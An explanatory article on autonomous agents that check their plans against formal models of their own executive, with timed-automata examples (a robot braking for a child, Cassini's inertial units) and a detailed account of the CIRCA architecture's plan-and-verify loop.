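# How an autonomous agent can check its plans against a formal model of its own executive

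## Plans, executives and why a correct plan can be executed wrongly

An autonomous agent is a robot or program that pursues goals without a person directing each step. Many such agents have two parts, a planner and an executive. The planner takes a goal and a description of the current situation, and searches in advance for a sequence of actions to reach the goal. The executive carries out that sequence. It reads sensors, starts and times actions, and handles the ones that fail. In a robot that fetches things around a house, the planner might produce "drive to the kitchen, pick up the cup, drive to the living room, put the cup down", and the executive would turn each step into motor commands at the right moment.

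Planners mostly reason about the world and assume that the executive works. In the usual scheme, each action has preconditions (what must hold before it starts) and effects (what will have changed when it ends). A plan is correct if each action's preconditions hold when that action starts and the goal holds at the end. This definition doesn't cover how often the executive reads its sensors or what it does when a step fails. Some agents therefore also have a formal model of their own executive, which they use before acting to check that it will run the plan as intended.

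### Why designers split the agent in two

Until about 1985, most researchers thought of execution as the easy part. According to Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, the standard robot of the period sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, made a plan and then ran the plan much as a computer runs a program, with no information flowing back. Planning was slow, so the world could change before the plan was finished and the plan would no longer apply. And when a step had an unexpected result, the robot carried on with the next steps even though they no longer fit the situation. Gat calls the symptom "running researcher syndrome", after the person chasing the robot to reach its emergency stop button.

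At least three groups then arrived more or less independently at the same remedy, which was to separate the fast computations from the slow ones. In Gat's version, a controller runs feedback loops, such as one for following a wall, and each pass through a loop takes a small, bounded time. A sequencer chooses which loop runs and responds to unexpected events, but does no searching. A deliberator plans, and the robot may switch behaviour several times before the deliberator returns an answer. The sequencer is the middle layer, which most later authors call the executive.

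The planner and the executive are separate because planning may take an unbounded time, while reactions have deadlines. *The CIRCA Model of Planning and Execution* (Goldman, Musliner and colleagues, 1997) gives the example of a simulated robot arm that uses a control architecture called CIRCA to pack parts from a conveyor belt into a box. If an emergency light goes on, the arm has 30 seconds to push a button. CIRCA may also have to work out how to pack a part of unfamiliar shape, and that search has no deadline. While the planner searches, the executive monitors the light and stacks the unfamiliar parts on a table.

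Gat acknowledges that the design rests on experience with the available algorithms, not on a theorem. "Fast" and "slow" are relative to how quickly the surroundings change, and a quick enough planner would make the split unnecessary. Planners have changed a great deal since 1998, but the split is still in use. *ChunkAct* (2026) describes a robot trial in which a language model does the planning. Over 22 seconds, the system calls the model eight times, but only at the start and after a can slips out of the gripper. Otherwise, the robot runs ready-made chunks of action. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot that keeps acting while a large model works out a correction, carrying out only the remaining actions that the correction will not change.

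### What an executive does

The simplest executive is a loop. It reads the sensors, selects the step or rule whose condition holds, starts the corresponding action, and waits until the next cycle is due. It can't detect changes between readings. Goldman and colleagues calculate the worst-case response time by adding the longest gap between two readings, the time the test takes, and the time the action takes. They also point out that testing and acting are separate events. Something may change after the executive has tested a condition and before the action takes effect, so an action can begin in a situation it wasn't intended for.

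Real executives have many more rules. The exact rules by which an executive turns a plan into behaviour are its execution semantics, and Ingrand (2024), in *Proskill*, a language for programming robot actions, spells them out for a drone's takeoff:

- Before takeoff the executive checks that the drone is on the ground and not moving, that the battery is good and that the drone has a valid position. If any check fails, the action returns without starting.
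- It marks the drone's motion as under control and sends the takeoff command.
- While the command runs, it keeps checking that motion is still under control and that the battery has not become critical. If either condition fails, it interrupts the takeoff.
- It raises an error if the takeoff lasts less than one second or more than three.
- At the end it reports success, or one of two kinds of failure: the drone is still on the ground, or it is in the air and unsafe.

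A planner would typically describe the same action in two lines, one for the condition before it (the drone is on the ground with a good battery) and one for the result (the drone is in the air). Ingrand calls the planner's version a descriptive model and the executive's version an operational one.

Two executives can also handle the same plan very differently. The executive in *EvoPlan* (2026) takes a few lines of code. It checks the preconditions, checks the route against a safety formula, sends the motion, and then records the effects that the planning model lists for the action. Nothing separately certifies that each skill produces those effects. Under Ingrand's rules, a takeoff would return a failure if the drone never left the ground. An executive like EvoPlan's could record the takeoff's effects anyway, and the planner would then be working from something that never happened.

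### A correct plan that goes wrong

The household robot's goal is now a clean living-room table with a full cup of tea on it. The planner produces a four-step plan: wipe the table, fetch the cup, drive to the table, put the cup down. If every action, run on its own and without interruption, has exactly the effects in the planner's model, the plan is correct. It can still fail in at least four ways, depending on the executive.

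The executive may read its sensors too rarely. Suppose a robot drives at half a metre per second and reads its range sensor every two seconds. Testing the reading takes 0.1 seconds and stopping takes 0.3. If a child steps out 75 centimetres ahead, the robot has 1.5 seconds to stop, but in the worst case it needs 2.4. If the child is equally likely to appear at any point in the sensor cycle, the robot hits the child in 45% of cases. In the other 55% it stops in time, so nothing appears wrong.

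Retries are a subtler problem, because designers add them to make a robot more reliable. Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough* describes the default program of this widely used robot navigation package, which replans the route once a second and allows six retries. When the robot gets stuck, the program can clear the stored obstacle maps, spin the robot, wait, or back up. Nav2's *Behavior Tree XML Nodes* sets the spin at 1.57 radians (a quarter turn), the wait at 5 seconds and the retreat at 15 centimetres. These recoveries are sensible for an empty robot, but if it is carrying a full cup of tea, the spin may well empty the cup. The robot then reaches the table, as the effects of "drive to the table" specify, but puts down an empty cup. The planner does not predict this because the spin was not in the plan, and planners generally assume that an action changes only what its effects mention.

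Some executives also change the order of steps. The one in *Making Robots Play by the Rules* (2025) may skip or reorder actions when something goes wrong, or call the planner for a new plan. Suppose someone is leaning on the table when the robot comes to wipe it. The executive skips the wiping, fetches the tea and puts it on the table, since the preconditions of those steps hold. It then can't go back and wipe the table, because wiping requires the table to be empty. The robot is stuck with one step left, although it has broken none of its rules.

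Finally, the robot may have a second task, such as driving to its charger when the battery runs low. Putting down a cup needs the arm, and driving to the charger needs the wheels. An executive that only checks whether those parts are free will run both tasks at once, so the robot will drive away from the table while its arm lowers the cup.

A better model of the world would not have prevented any of this on its own. *An Introspective Approach to Robot Plan Execution* (Bell, 2018) lists the simplifications that planners commonly make: the robot can observe everything relevant, the outcomes of actions are certain, and nobody else changes the scene. These simplifications do cause failures, but a planner with full information about children and people leaning on tables would still need the executive's polling period, its list of recoveries, and its rules for skipping and for running tasks together.

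### A machine with four states and one clock

Engineers can look for such failures before the system runs if they have a formal model, a description precise enough for a program to work out all the system's possible behaviours. In its simplest form, the model is a finite list of states and a list of transitions, the permitted steps from one state to another. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, for instance that the system never reaches a failure state. A model checker is a program that searches every behaviour of the model for a violation. If it finds one, it returns the steps that lead there, called a counterexample. If it finishes the search without finding one, the property holds for the model, which no number of successful trials could establish.

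States and transitions alone cannot express a time limit such as "within 1.5 seconds". Engineers express such limits with timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks that all advance at the same rate. A transition may carry a condition on a clock, called a guard, and may reset a clock to zero. A state may carry an invariant, which limits how long the machine can stay there. Uppaal is a model checker for timed automata. *A Tutorial on Uppaal 4.0* (Behrmann, David and Larsen, 2006) starts with a lamp that has three states (off, low and bright) and one clock. Pressing the button when the lamp is off switches it to low and resets the clock. A second press makes the lamp bright if the clock is below 5 and turns it off otherwise.

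A machine with four states and one clock, x, models the robot and the child. Uppaal compares clocks only with whole numbers, so x counts tenths of a second.

| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Obstacle | at any time; reset x to 0 |
| Obstacle | Stopped | x is at least 4 |
| Obstacle | Collision | x is at least 15 |
| Stopped | Driving | at any time |

The 4 is the fastest possible reaction, when the child appears just before a reading: one tenth of a second for the test and three for stopping. The 15 is the time to impact. An invariant on the state Obstacle sets the slowest reaction. If the executive reads the sensor once a second, the machine must leave Obstacle by the time x reaches 14 (10 + 1 + 3). Collision requires x to reach 15, so the machine can never enter it and the safety property holds. If the executive runs the same plan but reads the sensor every two seconds,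 the invariant becomes 24, and the checker can return a counterexample in which the machine starts in Driving, the child appears with x at 0, 15 tenths pass, and the machine enters Collision.

Small mistakes in such a model matter. Behrmann and colleagues show that a guard only permits a transition, whereas an invariant forces the machine to move on. If the modeller had written "x is at most 14" as a guard on the transition to Stopped, the modelled executive could have braked in time, but it could also have stayed in Obstacle until the collision.

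The example puts the robot and its surroundings into one machine. Larger models represent them separately and then combine them. In *Cross-Layer Formal Verification of Robotic Systems*, Raïs, Brunel and colleagues (2024) build one transition system for each component of a robot, so a global state consists of one state from each. They consider a robot that can drive but has no means of recharging, and check that it cannot drive for ever. This property fails when they combine the model of the executive with a model of the lower layer that allows any outcome at any time, because nothing in that model runs down the battery. The property holds once they add a battery that loses two units for every metre. It also holds, with a much smaller model, if they leave the battery out and check only behaviours in which the charge eventually becomes critical and stays critical.

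Raïs and colleagues care about the smaller model because the number of possible global states multiplies with each added component. Ten components with six states each can have 6¹⁰ global states, about 60 million, even without clocks. A modeller therefore has to leave details out, and the checker cannot find errors that depend on those details.

Raïs and colleagues check plans offline, during the design phase. An agent with a planner keeps producing new plans long after that phase, often with no engineer at hand to model each one. In principle, the agent could check each new plan itself before acting, by combining the plan with models of its executive and its surroundings. This raises the question of what an agent can and cannot gain by including its own executive in its reasoning.

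## What counts as a reflexive check, and what does not

Most of what agents know about themselves would not have helped save the tea. A robot may know its battery level, its arm's dimensions and which actions it can perform, and still be unable to work out that it will spin when it gets stuck. We should therefore be strict about which kinds of self-description count.

A check, in the relevant sense, takes place before the agent acts. The agent works out what could happen if it ran the plan, and compares this with a requirement such as "the cup stays full". Call the check reflexive if it meets four conditions:

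- The agent uses a model of its own executive, and not only of its surroundings, its body or the intended effects of its actions.
- The model has exact semantics. For any plan, it settles which behaviours are possible.
- The agent consults the model itself, with no person in between.
- The result can change the plan. The agent may repair the plan, pick another or refuse to run it.

This is a working definition, not an established term. An exact model can allow more than one outcome. For example, "When stuck, the executive either waits five seconds or spins a quarter turn" is exact because it rules out everything else.

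The household robot would meet all four conditions if its planner combined the tea plan with a model of the executive's recoveries and searched the combination before the robot set off. The search would find a counterexample in which something blocks the route, the robot gets stuck and spins, and the tea spills. The planner could then add a step to put a lid on the cup.

In the 1980s, programming-language researchers developed a similar idea, called reflection. Smith (1984), in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, gives the example of a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. The canoeist needs a description of what they were doing at that moment, since a general description of themselves would be useless. Their thinking must also affect how they paddle afterwards. Smith calls this two-way link between a system and its self-description a causal connection.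 Maes, in *Computational reflection*, defines a reflective system as one that reasons about itself in a causally connected way. Her example is a program that steers a robot arm. If someone pushes the arm, the position stored in the program changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. Such a system always represents the aspects it covers accurately, although Maes adds that no representation is ever complete.

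A check can be reflexive even if the model doesn't update when the executive changes. An engineer may have written the model by hand and stored it in a separate file. If a software update later changes the sensor period from one second to two, nothing corrects the file, and the checker goes on approving plans that will end in a collision. A stricter definition could require the model to change whenever the executive does, but it would exclude every hand-written model, including the accurate ones. The agent must also be able to alter its plan, but it doesn't have to be able to alter its executive.

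### Doyle's reflexive interpreters

The word "reflexive" has an earlier use for programs that model themselves. In his MIT thesis proposal, *Reflexive Interpreters*, Doyle (1978) wanted to build what John McCarthy had called an advice taker, a program that people can tell new facts and advise on how to use them. Much useful advice concerns the program's own state. One of Doyle's examples is "Be very careful if you discover a contradiction", which a program can follow only if it has some description of what it is doing.

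Doyle's interpreter does roughly the job of an executive, although it also builds plans as it runs. It repeatedly finds the applicable actions, chooses one, and executes it. Doyle thought the simplest way to describe this program to itself was to write it in the language it interprets, which makes it a meta-circular interpreter (Wadler, 2016, *Papers we love*). The program can then examine its own workings just as it examines any other plan.

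John Reynolds's *Definitional Interpreters* (1972) observes that people had almost always defined higher-order languages, in which programs can pass functions around as data, by writing interpreters for them. But an interpreter written in the language it defines can leave the meaning of basic commands undefined. If it carries out "wait" by calling "wait", its text doesn't specify whether other tasks may run during the wait. This matters for a robot that might drive off while its arm is lowering a cup. Someone has to define the basic commands in another way before the model is exact.

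Doyle separates two kinds of self-knowledge. The interpreter's text provides static self-knowledge, which covers how the program works in general. To understand its behaviour as it happens, the program must also be able to inspect its current goals and activities, which Doyle proposed to record in a shared database. The program could then detect that it was looping, making errors or wasting effort. Smith later made much the same point about ordinary Lisp interpreters written in Lisp: they provide no way for the description to include the running process's state from moment to moment.

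An agent that checks a plan halfway through needs static knowledge, such as the fact that the executive spins after a failed drive. It also needs knowledge of current activity, such as the fact that the robot is holding a cup and has used two of its six retries, because this determines where the search has to start.

Doyle thought it would be impossibly inefficient for a program to consult all this before every action, so he proposed doing the reasoning in advance, by compiling general plans into specialised ones. The compiler would use the model of the interpreter to work out which tests and choices a particular plan doesn't need. In one of his examples, a small Lisp evaluator calls itself on an expression already known to be a single symbol, and the compiler replaces the call with a table lookup. A compiled plan may also leave out unlikely cases. If one occurs, the resulting error makes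 the system return to the general plan.

This comes very close to a reflexive check, because the program uses an exact model of its own interpreter and changes the plan as a result. But the compiler tries to make the plan run faster and does not check whether the plan could do something bad. Doyle noted in a footnote that a deep understanding of the interpreter would require the kind of logical analysis that a plan verifier produces. The document is only a proposal, so it offers no evidence that such a system would have worked.

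### Self-awareness, self-monitoring and self-explanation

In April 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a workshop on self-aware computer systems. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri's *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems* distinguishes three things that people often confuse. A system with explicit self-awareness has a full model of itself, including, for example, its history, situation, abilities, goals and knowledge, in a form that its general reasoning system can use. Self-monitoring means that a system watches, evaluates and intervenes in its own internal processes. This may involve no general reasoning, as in the report's examples of operating systems and insects. Self-explanation is the ability to recount and justify one's actions and inferences.

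A self-monitoring robot might notice during the spin that the cup is tilting, and stop. A self-explaining robot could tell its owner afterwards that it spun because it was stuck. Neither robot needed to know anything about spinning when it left the kitchen. Amir and colleagues borrow a closer example from McCarthy, in which a self-aware swimming robot, unlike a fish, could review how it swam while it is not swimming, in order to swim better next time. A reflexive check also happens while the agent is not executing the plan, but it examines what the agent is going to do instead of what it has already done.

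That places the reflexive check nearest to explicit self-awareness, since it uses a self-model to reason about future actions. But it needs far less. The model can leave out the agent's history and everything it knows about other agents' beliefs, and the reasoner can be a model checker that does nothing else. Under a strict reading of the report's definition, an agent with only a reflexive check would not be explicitly self-aware. An explicitly self-aware agent can also lack a reflexive check. The report describes CASSIE, a program that has a symbol for itself, has beliefs about itself, and can report its past actions in the right tense, but none of these abilities would reveal what its next plan will do.

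Even sophisticated self-monitoring can come too late. Shrobe, Laddaga and colleagues (2007) describe AWDRAT, a layer of software that engineers add to an existing program to check whether its behaviour matches what the designers intended. AWDRAT is a runtime monitor, a program that watches execution and reports when behaviour departs from a model or rule. Such a monitor can catch things that no model of the executive would have predicted, such as a break-in. But it can detect a problem only after the behaviour has begun, and some effects can't be undone.

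### Models of the body, of capabilities and of design

Some agents do reason about themselves before acting, but with a model of something other than the executive. For the robot with the tea, the differences look like this:

| What the model describes | A question it can answer |
|---|---|
| The body | Can the arm reach the far side of the table? |
| Capabilities | What must hold before "drive to the table" starts, and what holds when it ends? |
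| Design | Which procedures would have to change for the robot to collect empty cups? |
| The executive | If something blocks the route, can the robot spin while holding the cup? |

A model of the robot's body is the easiest to distinguish from a model of its executive. *Embodied Self-Aware Computing Systems* (Hoffmann et al., 2020) lists distinguishing one's body from the environment and having a model of that body among the characteristics of such a system. Two robots with identical bodies can run different executives, so one may spin when stuck while the other does not. The body model still matters for the check, because whether a spin spills the tea depends on how fast the robot turns and how it holds the cup.

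Capability lists are harder to classify, because they can meet three of the four conditions. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) proposes one for belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs built around beliefs about the world, goals, and the plans they have committed to. The agent keeps a self-model that lists each action with its preconditions and postconditions in a planning notation. While an action runs, the agent compares its observations with the expected postconditions. An action that fails repeatedly goes from "functional" to "suspect" to "deprecated". The agent then patches its plans with another action or learns a new description of the old one. In the paper's example, a Mars rover finds its usual route between two waypoints blocked. If it gets there by a detour but takes too long, it keeps the action and updates the drive's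 expected duration.

This self-model belongs to the agent, has a formal notation and leads to changes in plans. But it doesn't describe how the executive runs an action, and is only as detailed as the two-line description of a takeoff that a planner would use. A spin doesn't stop "drive to the table" from meeting its postcondition, so the action remains functional and the robot can go on delivering empty cups. A designer could add "the cup is still full" to the postconditions, but then the robot would find out about the spin by spilling the first cup.

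Stringer and colleagues don't assume that their self-model is complete. They expect that some patched plans will need fresh verification, and they propose a model checker built for agent programs to do it. If the rover ran that checker itself, and the checker explored the plan as the language's interpreter would run it, then that checking, rather than the list of capabilities, would make this part of the architecture a reflexive check.

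The third neighbour is a model of the agent's design. *Model-Based Reflection for Agent Evolution* (Murdock, 2000) describes REM, a program that runs other agents and redesigns them when they get a task they weren't built for. REM works from models written in Task-Method-Knowledge Language (TMKL). A task records what a piece of the agent is for, with the conditions before and after it. A method records how the agent does the task, as a machine with states and transitions, where each state refers to a smaller task. The rest of the model covers the knowledge that tasks and methods use. REM's interpreter can run such a model directly, starting at the first state and working through the machine. TMKL can therefore describe execution quite precisely, and REM even has a TMKL model of itself.

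Murdock tested REM on ADDAM, an agent that plans how to take devices apart and carries out the plans in simulation. He asked for a roof to be assembled from boards and screws instead, so REM inverted parts of ADDAM. One change reversed actions, such as turning "unscrew" into "screw", when ADDAM added them to a plan. Another reversed them when ADDAM picked them to execute. If both changes are active, they cancel out and the agent still takes things apart.

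A reflexive check would look for this kind of mistake before running anything, but REM doesn't. Murdock explains that the model of ADDAM isn't detailed enough to reveal the double reversal, and that proving it from a more detailed model could often be intractable. So REM leaves the choice between the changes open, runs the altered agent, and learns from success and failure which combination works. On a roof that allows only one order of assembly, REM's running time stayed nearly level as the number of boards grew, while a general-purpose planner and pure trial and error slowed down by several orders of magnitude. On an easier roof, the planner alone was faster.

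The trials had no physical consequences because they took place in simulation, whereas a robot learning this way in a living room would have to pour out real tea before it learned. REM also handles deadlines poorly, and deadlines matter a great deal in execution. Murdock gives the example of a goal with a two-hour limit, which REM might try to meet by combining two one-hour tasks. It would miss the deadline because the time it spends building and monitoring the tasks also counts.

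### Hard cases

Reading a battery gauge is not a reflexive check, because the gauge measures the body and contains no model of the executive. McCarthy (2004), in *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?*, puts battery level among the "easy aspects of state", and Amir and colleagues call monitoring it a simple form of awareness. An agent may change its plans because of the reading, for instance by going to the charger at 20%. The reading can also be an input to a reflexive check, since the charge often decides what the executive does. Ingrand's drone, for example, interrupts its takeoff if the battery becomes critical. Without the rule about interrupting, one could not tell from a reading of 12% whether the drone would finish its climb.

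When engineers verify an executive before launch, the check isn't reflexive, because people consult the model rather than the agent itself. The engineers do have the right kind of model, and they can check it much more thoroughly than most agents could. NASA researchers did this for the executive of the Remote Agent, software that controlled a spacecraft in 1999. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, note that certification in fields such as aviation and healthcare often includes verification against a regulator's requirements. Verification by people still isn't reflexive when the agent is designed to help them. Dennis and Fisher (2020), in *Verifiable Self-Aware Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, advocate agents that expose their intentions, partly because this lets researchers apply formal verification to the agents' decisions.

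A check counts as reflexive only if the agent runs it itself. This condition singles out the problem of plans that are created when the engineers are no longer there and that their proof may not cover. It does not mean that a reflexive check is better. A plan seems no safer because the robot approved it, and for safety, a proof that covers every plan the executive could receive seems more valuable than a robot's check of today's plan.

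A check still counts as reflexive if the robot sends its plan to a remote computer that runs the model checker automatically and returns a verdict, because the robot is the one consulting the model. It doesn't count if engineers draw a rule from their own verification, such as "never drive with an open cup", and build it into the planner. The robot then benefits from a check that somebody else made, and it can't repeat that check for a plan to which the rule doesn't apply.

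The next example is a simulator that contains the robot and the room but not the control loop. The planner runs its plan in the simulator, and the simulated robot performs each step as written. When the child steps out, the simulated robot starts to brake at once and always stops in time. The real robot may not stop in time, because it reads its sensor only every two seconds. More realistic physics would not fix this, because the simulator does not include the executive.

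If the robot's loop is fast, leaving it out of the simulator makes almost no difference to sensor timing. A robot that moves at half a metre per second and reads its sensor a thousand times a second travels only half a millimetre between readings. But a faster loop doesn't remove retries or rules for skipping steps. It just lets the robot start its spin sooner. An engineer can account for these by putting the actual executive program into the simulator. The program then acts as its own model, and an agent that ran this simulation before acting could meet all four conditions, even though a simulation follows only one course of events at a time.

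Finally, an agent may describe itself in prose, as a language model does when someone asks how it works. Suppose the household robot keeps this note about its executive: "If I get stuck, I try a few manoeuvres to get free, and if that doesn't help I ask for assistance." The note describes the executive, the robot can consult it, and doing so may well change a plan, but the note isn't exact. It leaves out how many manoeuvres the robot tries and whether it first puts down what it is carrying. Two readers could derive different behaviour from it, and a model checker couldn't derive any.

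The best objection to requiring exactness is that an exact model can be wrong. The tea plan would pass a check against a formal model with an outdated list of recoveries, while the vague note might prompt a sensible planner to put a lid on the cup. The note is more useful in that case, and a designer without a formal model would do well to keep it. But the planner can't use the note to show that the robot will never spin while holding a cup, because "a few manoeuvres" doesn't rule anything out.

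## How CIRCA verifies a plan together with the executive that will run it

CIRCA (Cooperative Intelligent Real-Time Control Architecture), which ran the packing arm with the emergency light, meets all four conditions for a reflexive check. While its robot, aircraft or spacecraft is operating, CIRCA writes new plans and checks each one against a formal model of how the executive will run it. If the check fails, CIRCA changes the plan. David Musliner, Edmund Durfee and Kang Shin introduced CIRCA in 1993, and Musliner and Robert Goldman continued to develop it with others for more than two decades.

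CIRCA's designers first worked out a theory of how plans should run, then built an executive simple enough to follow it, rather than taking the more obvious approach of modelling an existing executive. Goldman, Bryce and colleagues (2018), in *HyCIRCA*, explain that the executive can run plans just as the planner's model predicts because it has no other function. It has no recovery manoeuvres of its own and no rules for skipping steps, so if a CIRCA robot spins when it gets stuck, that spin is part of the plan and has been checked with it.

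### The planner, the scheduler and the loop

CIRCA runs a planner, the AI Subsystem, and an executive, the Real-Time Subsystem, at the same time. Inside the AI Subsystem, a mission planner divides a long mission into phases and decides how much time to spend planning each phase. The Controller Synthesis Module then writes a plan for one phase, and a scheduler fits that plan into a loop that the executive can run.

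A CIRCA plan is a set of reactions rather than a sequence of steps. Each reaction is a test-action pair, which consists of a test on the current sensor readings and an action to take if the test succeeds. Goldman, Pelican and Musliner, in *Hard Real-time Mode Logic Synthesis for Hybrid Control*, describe a 1999 trial in which CIRCA flew two simulated uncrewed aircraft on an attack mission. Between waypoints, each aircraft's executive cycled through pairs such as these:

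- If the aircraft has reached its waypoint, head for the next one.
- If enemy radar has picked up the aircraft, release chaff (strips of metal that confuse radar).
- If a valid ground target is near and this aircraft is in the lead, attack it.

The executive only runs this loop. Even its communication with the planner takes place inside test-action pairs, so the loop's timing accounts for it. The executive has no clock, and its tests use only current sensor readings, not anything it remembers. It therefore could not count to six retries, as Nav2's default program does, unless something outside it kept the count and supplied it as a sensor reading. This restricts what plans can do, but it also means that the checker never has to account for information stored in the executive.

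Each plan must keep the system safe, even after achieving its goals, until the planner has written the next one.

### Four kinds of change, and preemption

An engineer describes the world to CIRCA as a list of transitions, each with preconditions, postconditions and limits on how long it takes. One of CIRCA's standard examples, which its developers took from Gat, is the Cassini spacecraft going into orbit around Saturn. A lecture slide lists three difficulties: no communication with Earth, only about an hour to complete the task, and engines that had been idle for several years. The spacecraft must burn its main engine while an inertial reference unit, which senses how the craft is turning, keeps it on course.

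*Model-based Verification for Automatic Synthesis of Real-time Controllers* (Goldman, Musliner and Pelican, 2001) gives one transition of each type. The paper lists the delays without units, and they are interpreted as seconds in the table.

| Type | What it describes | Cassini example | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Something the executive does | Start warming up a unit | At most 1 s |
| Temporal | A process that may have an effect after some time | A burn with a broken active unit leads to failure | At least 5 s |
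| Event | A sudden change in the world | A working unit breaks | None; it can happen at any moment |
| Reliable temporal | A process that will finish if nothing interrupts it | The unit warms up | 45 to 90 s |

An action has only a latest time and a threat has only an earliest time, so the checker considers the slowest possible response to the fastest possible danger. An event may also never happen. HyCIRCA's developers compare this pessimism to Murphy's law, under which anything bad that can happen will happen, and at the worst moment.

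CIRCA keeps a system safe mainly through preemption. One transition preempts another in a given state if it must occur before the other could. If a burn with a broken unit takes at least 5 seconds to end in failure, an action that is certain to take effect within 1 second preempts the failure. For a single state, the planner only has to compare the latest time the action could take effect with the earliest time the threat could occur.

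That comparison is not enough when a threat carries over from one state to the next. Suppose the executive needs two actions to get the spacecraft out of danger, and each takes up to 3 seconds. Each action finishes within the 5-second limit, but together they can take 6 seconds. Goldman and colleagues use the example of a bomb in a room. Whether you can throw it out of the window in time depends on how long its timer had been running before you reached it. That depends on everything the plan did earlier, so they brought in a model checker.

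Preempting a threat may also just postpone it. *Guiding Planner Backjumping Using Verifier Traces* (Goldman, Pelican and Musliner, 2004) describes the 2004 version of the planner, which counts a threat as handled only when an action leads to a state where the threat's preconditions no longer hold.

### Planning and checking in one loop

The Controller Synthesis Module must choose an action for every state the system could reach. It can't list those states in advance, because its own choices decide which ones are reachable. So it builds the plan piece by piece:

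1. Choose a reachable state that has no action yet. At the start, only the initial states are reachable.
2. Choose an action for that state, or decide to rely on a process such as the warm-up, or to do nothing.
3. Run the model checker on the plan so far.
4. If the checker finds a path to failure, use that counterexample to pick an earlier decision, change it, and continue from there.
5. If it finds no such path, work out again which states are reachable.
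6. Stop if every reachable state now has a decision. Otherwise, return to step 1.

CIRCA leaves all timing to the model checker and the scheduler, so the planner's states include facts such as "engine on" but no times. If the states also recorded how far each process had got, their number could grow by a factor of kⁿ for n processes that each take up to k time units. With five processes of up to 90 seconds each, counted in whole seconds, that is a factor of about 5.9 billion. The planner might then also produce instructions that the executive could not follow, such as taking one action when a clock reads exactly 20 and another otherwise.

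In step 4, CIRCA finds which decision to change by translating the states and transitions on the counterexample back into the decisions that allowed them. It then returns directly to the most recent of those. Suppose the planner decides to start the engine with a cold backup unit, and then makes ten decisions about sending data home. If the counterexample runs from the start of the burn through a broken unit to failure, none of those ten decisions allowed it, so CIRCA goes straight back to the decision about the engine. A simpler method, undoing the latest decision and trying an alternative, would waste time on the other ten. Goldman and colleagues call CIRCA's method backjumping and prove that, if the checker is correct, it never skips a safe plan.

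The checker runs after every choice, so it usually checks an unfinished plan. It treats any state that has no action yet as a safe haven, where a behaviour ends and counts as a success. Otherwise, it would reject nearly every unfinished plan because the planner had not yet dealt with the dangers in the remaining states.

This can't cause a false alarm. Every state on a path to failure already has its action, and choosing actions for other states won't remove that path. But the checker may well miss a danger beyond a safe haven, so passing an intermediate check is only provisional. By the end, every reachable state has a decision, no havens are left, and the last check covers the whole plan. (A state that the engineer's transitions cannot produce at all is another matter.)

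CIRCA checks safety throughout planning but checks goals only when the plan is complete. An unfinished plan that doesn't reach its goal may still reach it once the planner has filled in the rest, so rejecting it early would be a mistake.

### How the executive gets into the automaton

CIRCA translates a plan into timed automata to check it. In the 1999 version, the complete model combines one automaton for each temporal and reliable temporal process, one for the choice of action, and one for the execution of each action.

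The automaton for a threat, such as burning with a broken unit, begins in a disabled state. When the threat's preconditions hold, it moves to an enabled state. If they stop holding, it returns to the disabled state. If they hold for the full minimum delay, it moves to a ready state, and from then on the threat can occur at any time.

The automaton for an action is similar, but it also has to represent the delay between reading the sensors and acting, which Goldman and colleagues call the "sense-act gap".

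By 2004 the translation also tested whether the executive is fast enough. The automaton has one state for each state in the plan, with a transition for the chosen action and one for each way the world might change. If the plan is meant to preempt one of those world transitions, the translation redirects it to the failure state, even if it would lead somewhere harmless. If that transition can occur, the executive is slower than the plan requires, so the plan is invalid. The checker then only has to determine whether the automaton can reach the failure state.

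Goldman, Pelican and Musliner (2011), in *A Loop Acceleration Technique to Speed Up Verification of Automatically-Generated Plans*, print the automaton for the beginning of a Cassini plan. The engine and both inertial units are off, and the planner has decided to start warming up the second unit. Three clocks matter:

- Clock 1 measures how long the executive has had to act. An invariant keeps it at or below 1, so the executive must start the warm-up by then.
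- Clock 2 measures how long the spacecraft has gone without starting its burn. Failure becomes possible when it reaches 1,000.
- Clock 3 starts with the warm-up. In this version the unit can be ready from 45 onwards, and must be ready by 60.

Starting the warm-up resets clocks 1 and 3 but leaves clock 2 running, which lets the model track a danger across several states, as with the bomb's timer. Starting the engine resets clock 2.

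The limit on clock 1 is an assumption about the executive, and the scheduler has to make sure it holds. Using the worst-case time for every test and action, the scheduler arranges the test-action pairs in a loop so that the executive reaches each pair often enough to meet its deadline. If no arrangement works, the planner has to revise the plan. A plan can therefore pass the model checker and still fail at scheduling, because it requires more reactions than the executive has time to perform.

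### Cassini with and without the polling loop

The table of transitions gives most of the numbers for a small example. Starting a warm-up takes at most 1 second, and the warm-up takes 45 to 90 seconds. If the active unit breaks during a burn, the spacecraft may fail from 5 seconds later. Two more numbers are assumptions that do not come from the 2001 paper:

- **Assumption 1:** switching to a backup unit that is already warm takes up to 1 second.
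- **Assumption 2:** the executive tests for a broken unit every T seconds.

To keep the example small, the backup never breaks and the executive can't stop the burn.

The automaton needs two clocks. Clock f measures the time since the unit broke, and clock p measures the time since the last test. During the switch, p also measures the time since switching began.

| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
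| Burning | Burning | p is T, and the test finds the unit intact; reset p |
| Burning | Broken | at any time; reset f |
| Broken | Switching | p is T, and the test finds the break; reset p |
| Switching | Backup active | at any time |
| Broken or Switching | Failure | f is at least 5 |

Invariants keep p at or below T in Burning and Broken, and at or below 1 in Switching. In the worst case, a unit breaks immediately after a test. The executive then takes T seconds to detect the failure and up to 1 second to switch, so the spacecraft may be without a working unit for T + 1 seconds.

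If T is 3, the worst case is 4 seconds, so clock f never reaches 5 and the plan is safe. If T is 6, the worst case is 7 seconds, and the checker can return a counterexample in which a test finds the unit intact, the unit breaks immediately afterward, and the spacecraft fails 5 seconds later, one second before the next test is due. T = 4 is also too slow, because the worst case is then 5 seconds and the spacecraft can fail at exactly 5 seconds.

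A check that ignores the polling loop would assume that the switch starts immediately after the break. It would compare 1 second with 5 and pass both plans, because its model doesn't include T.

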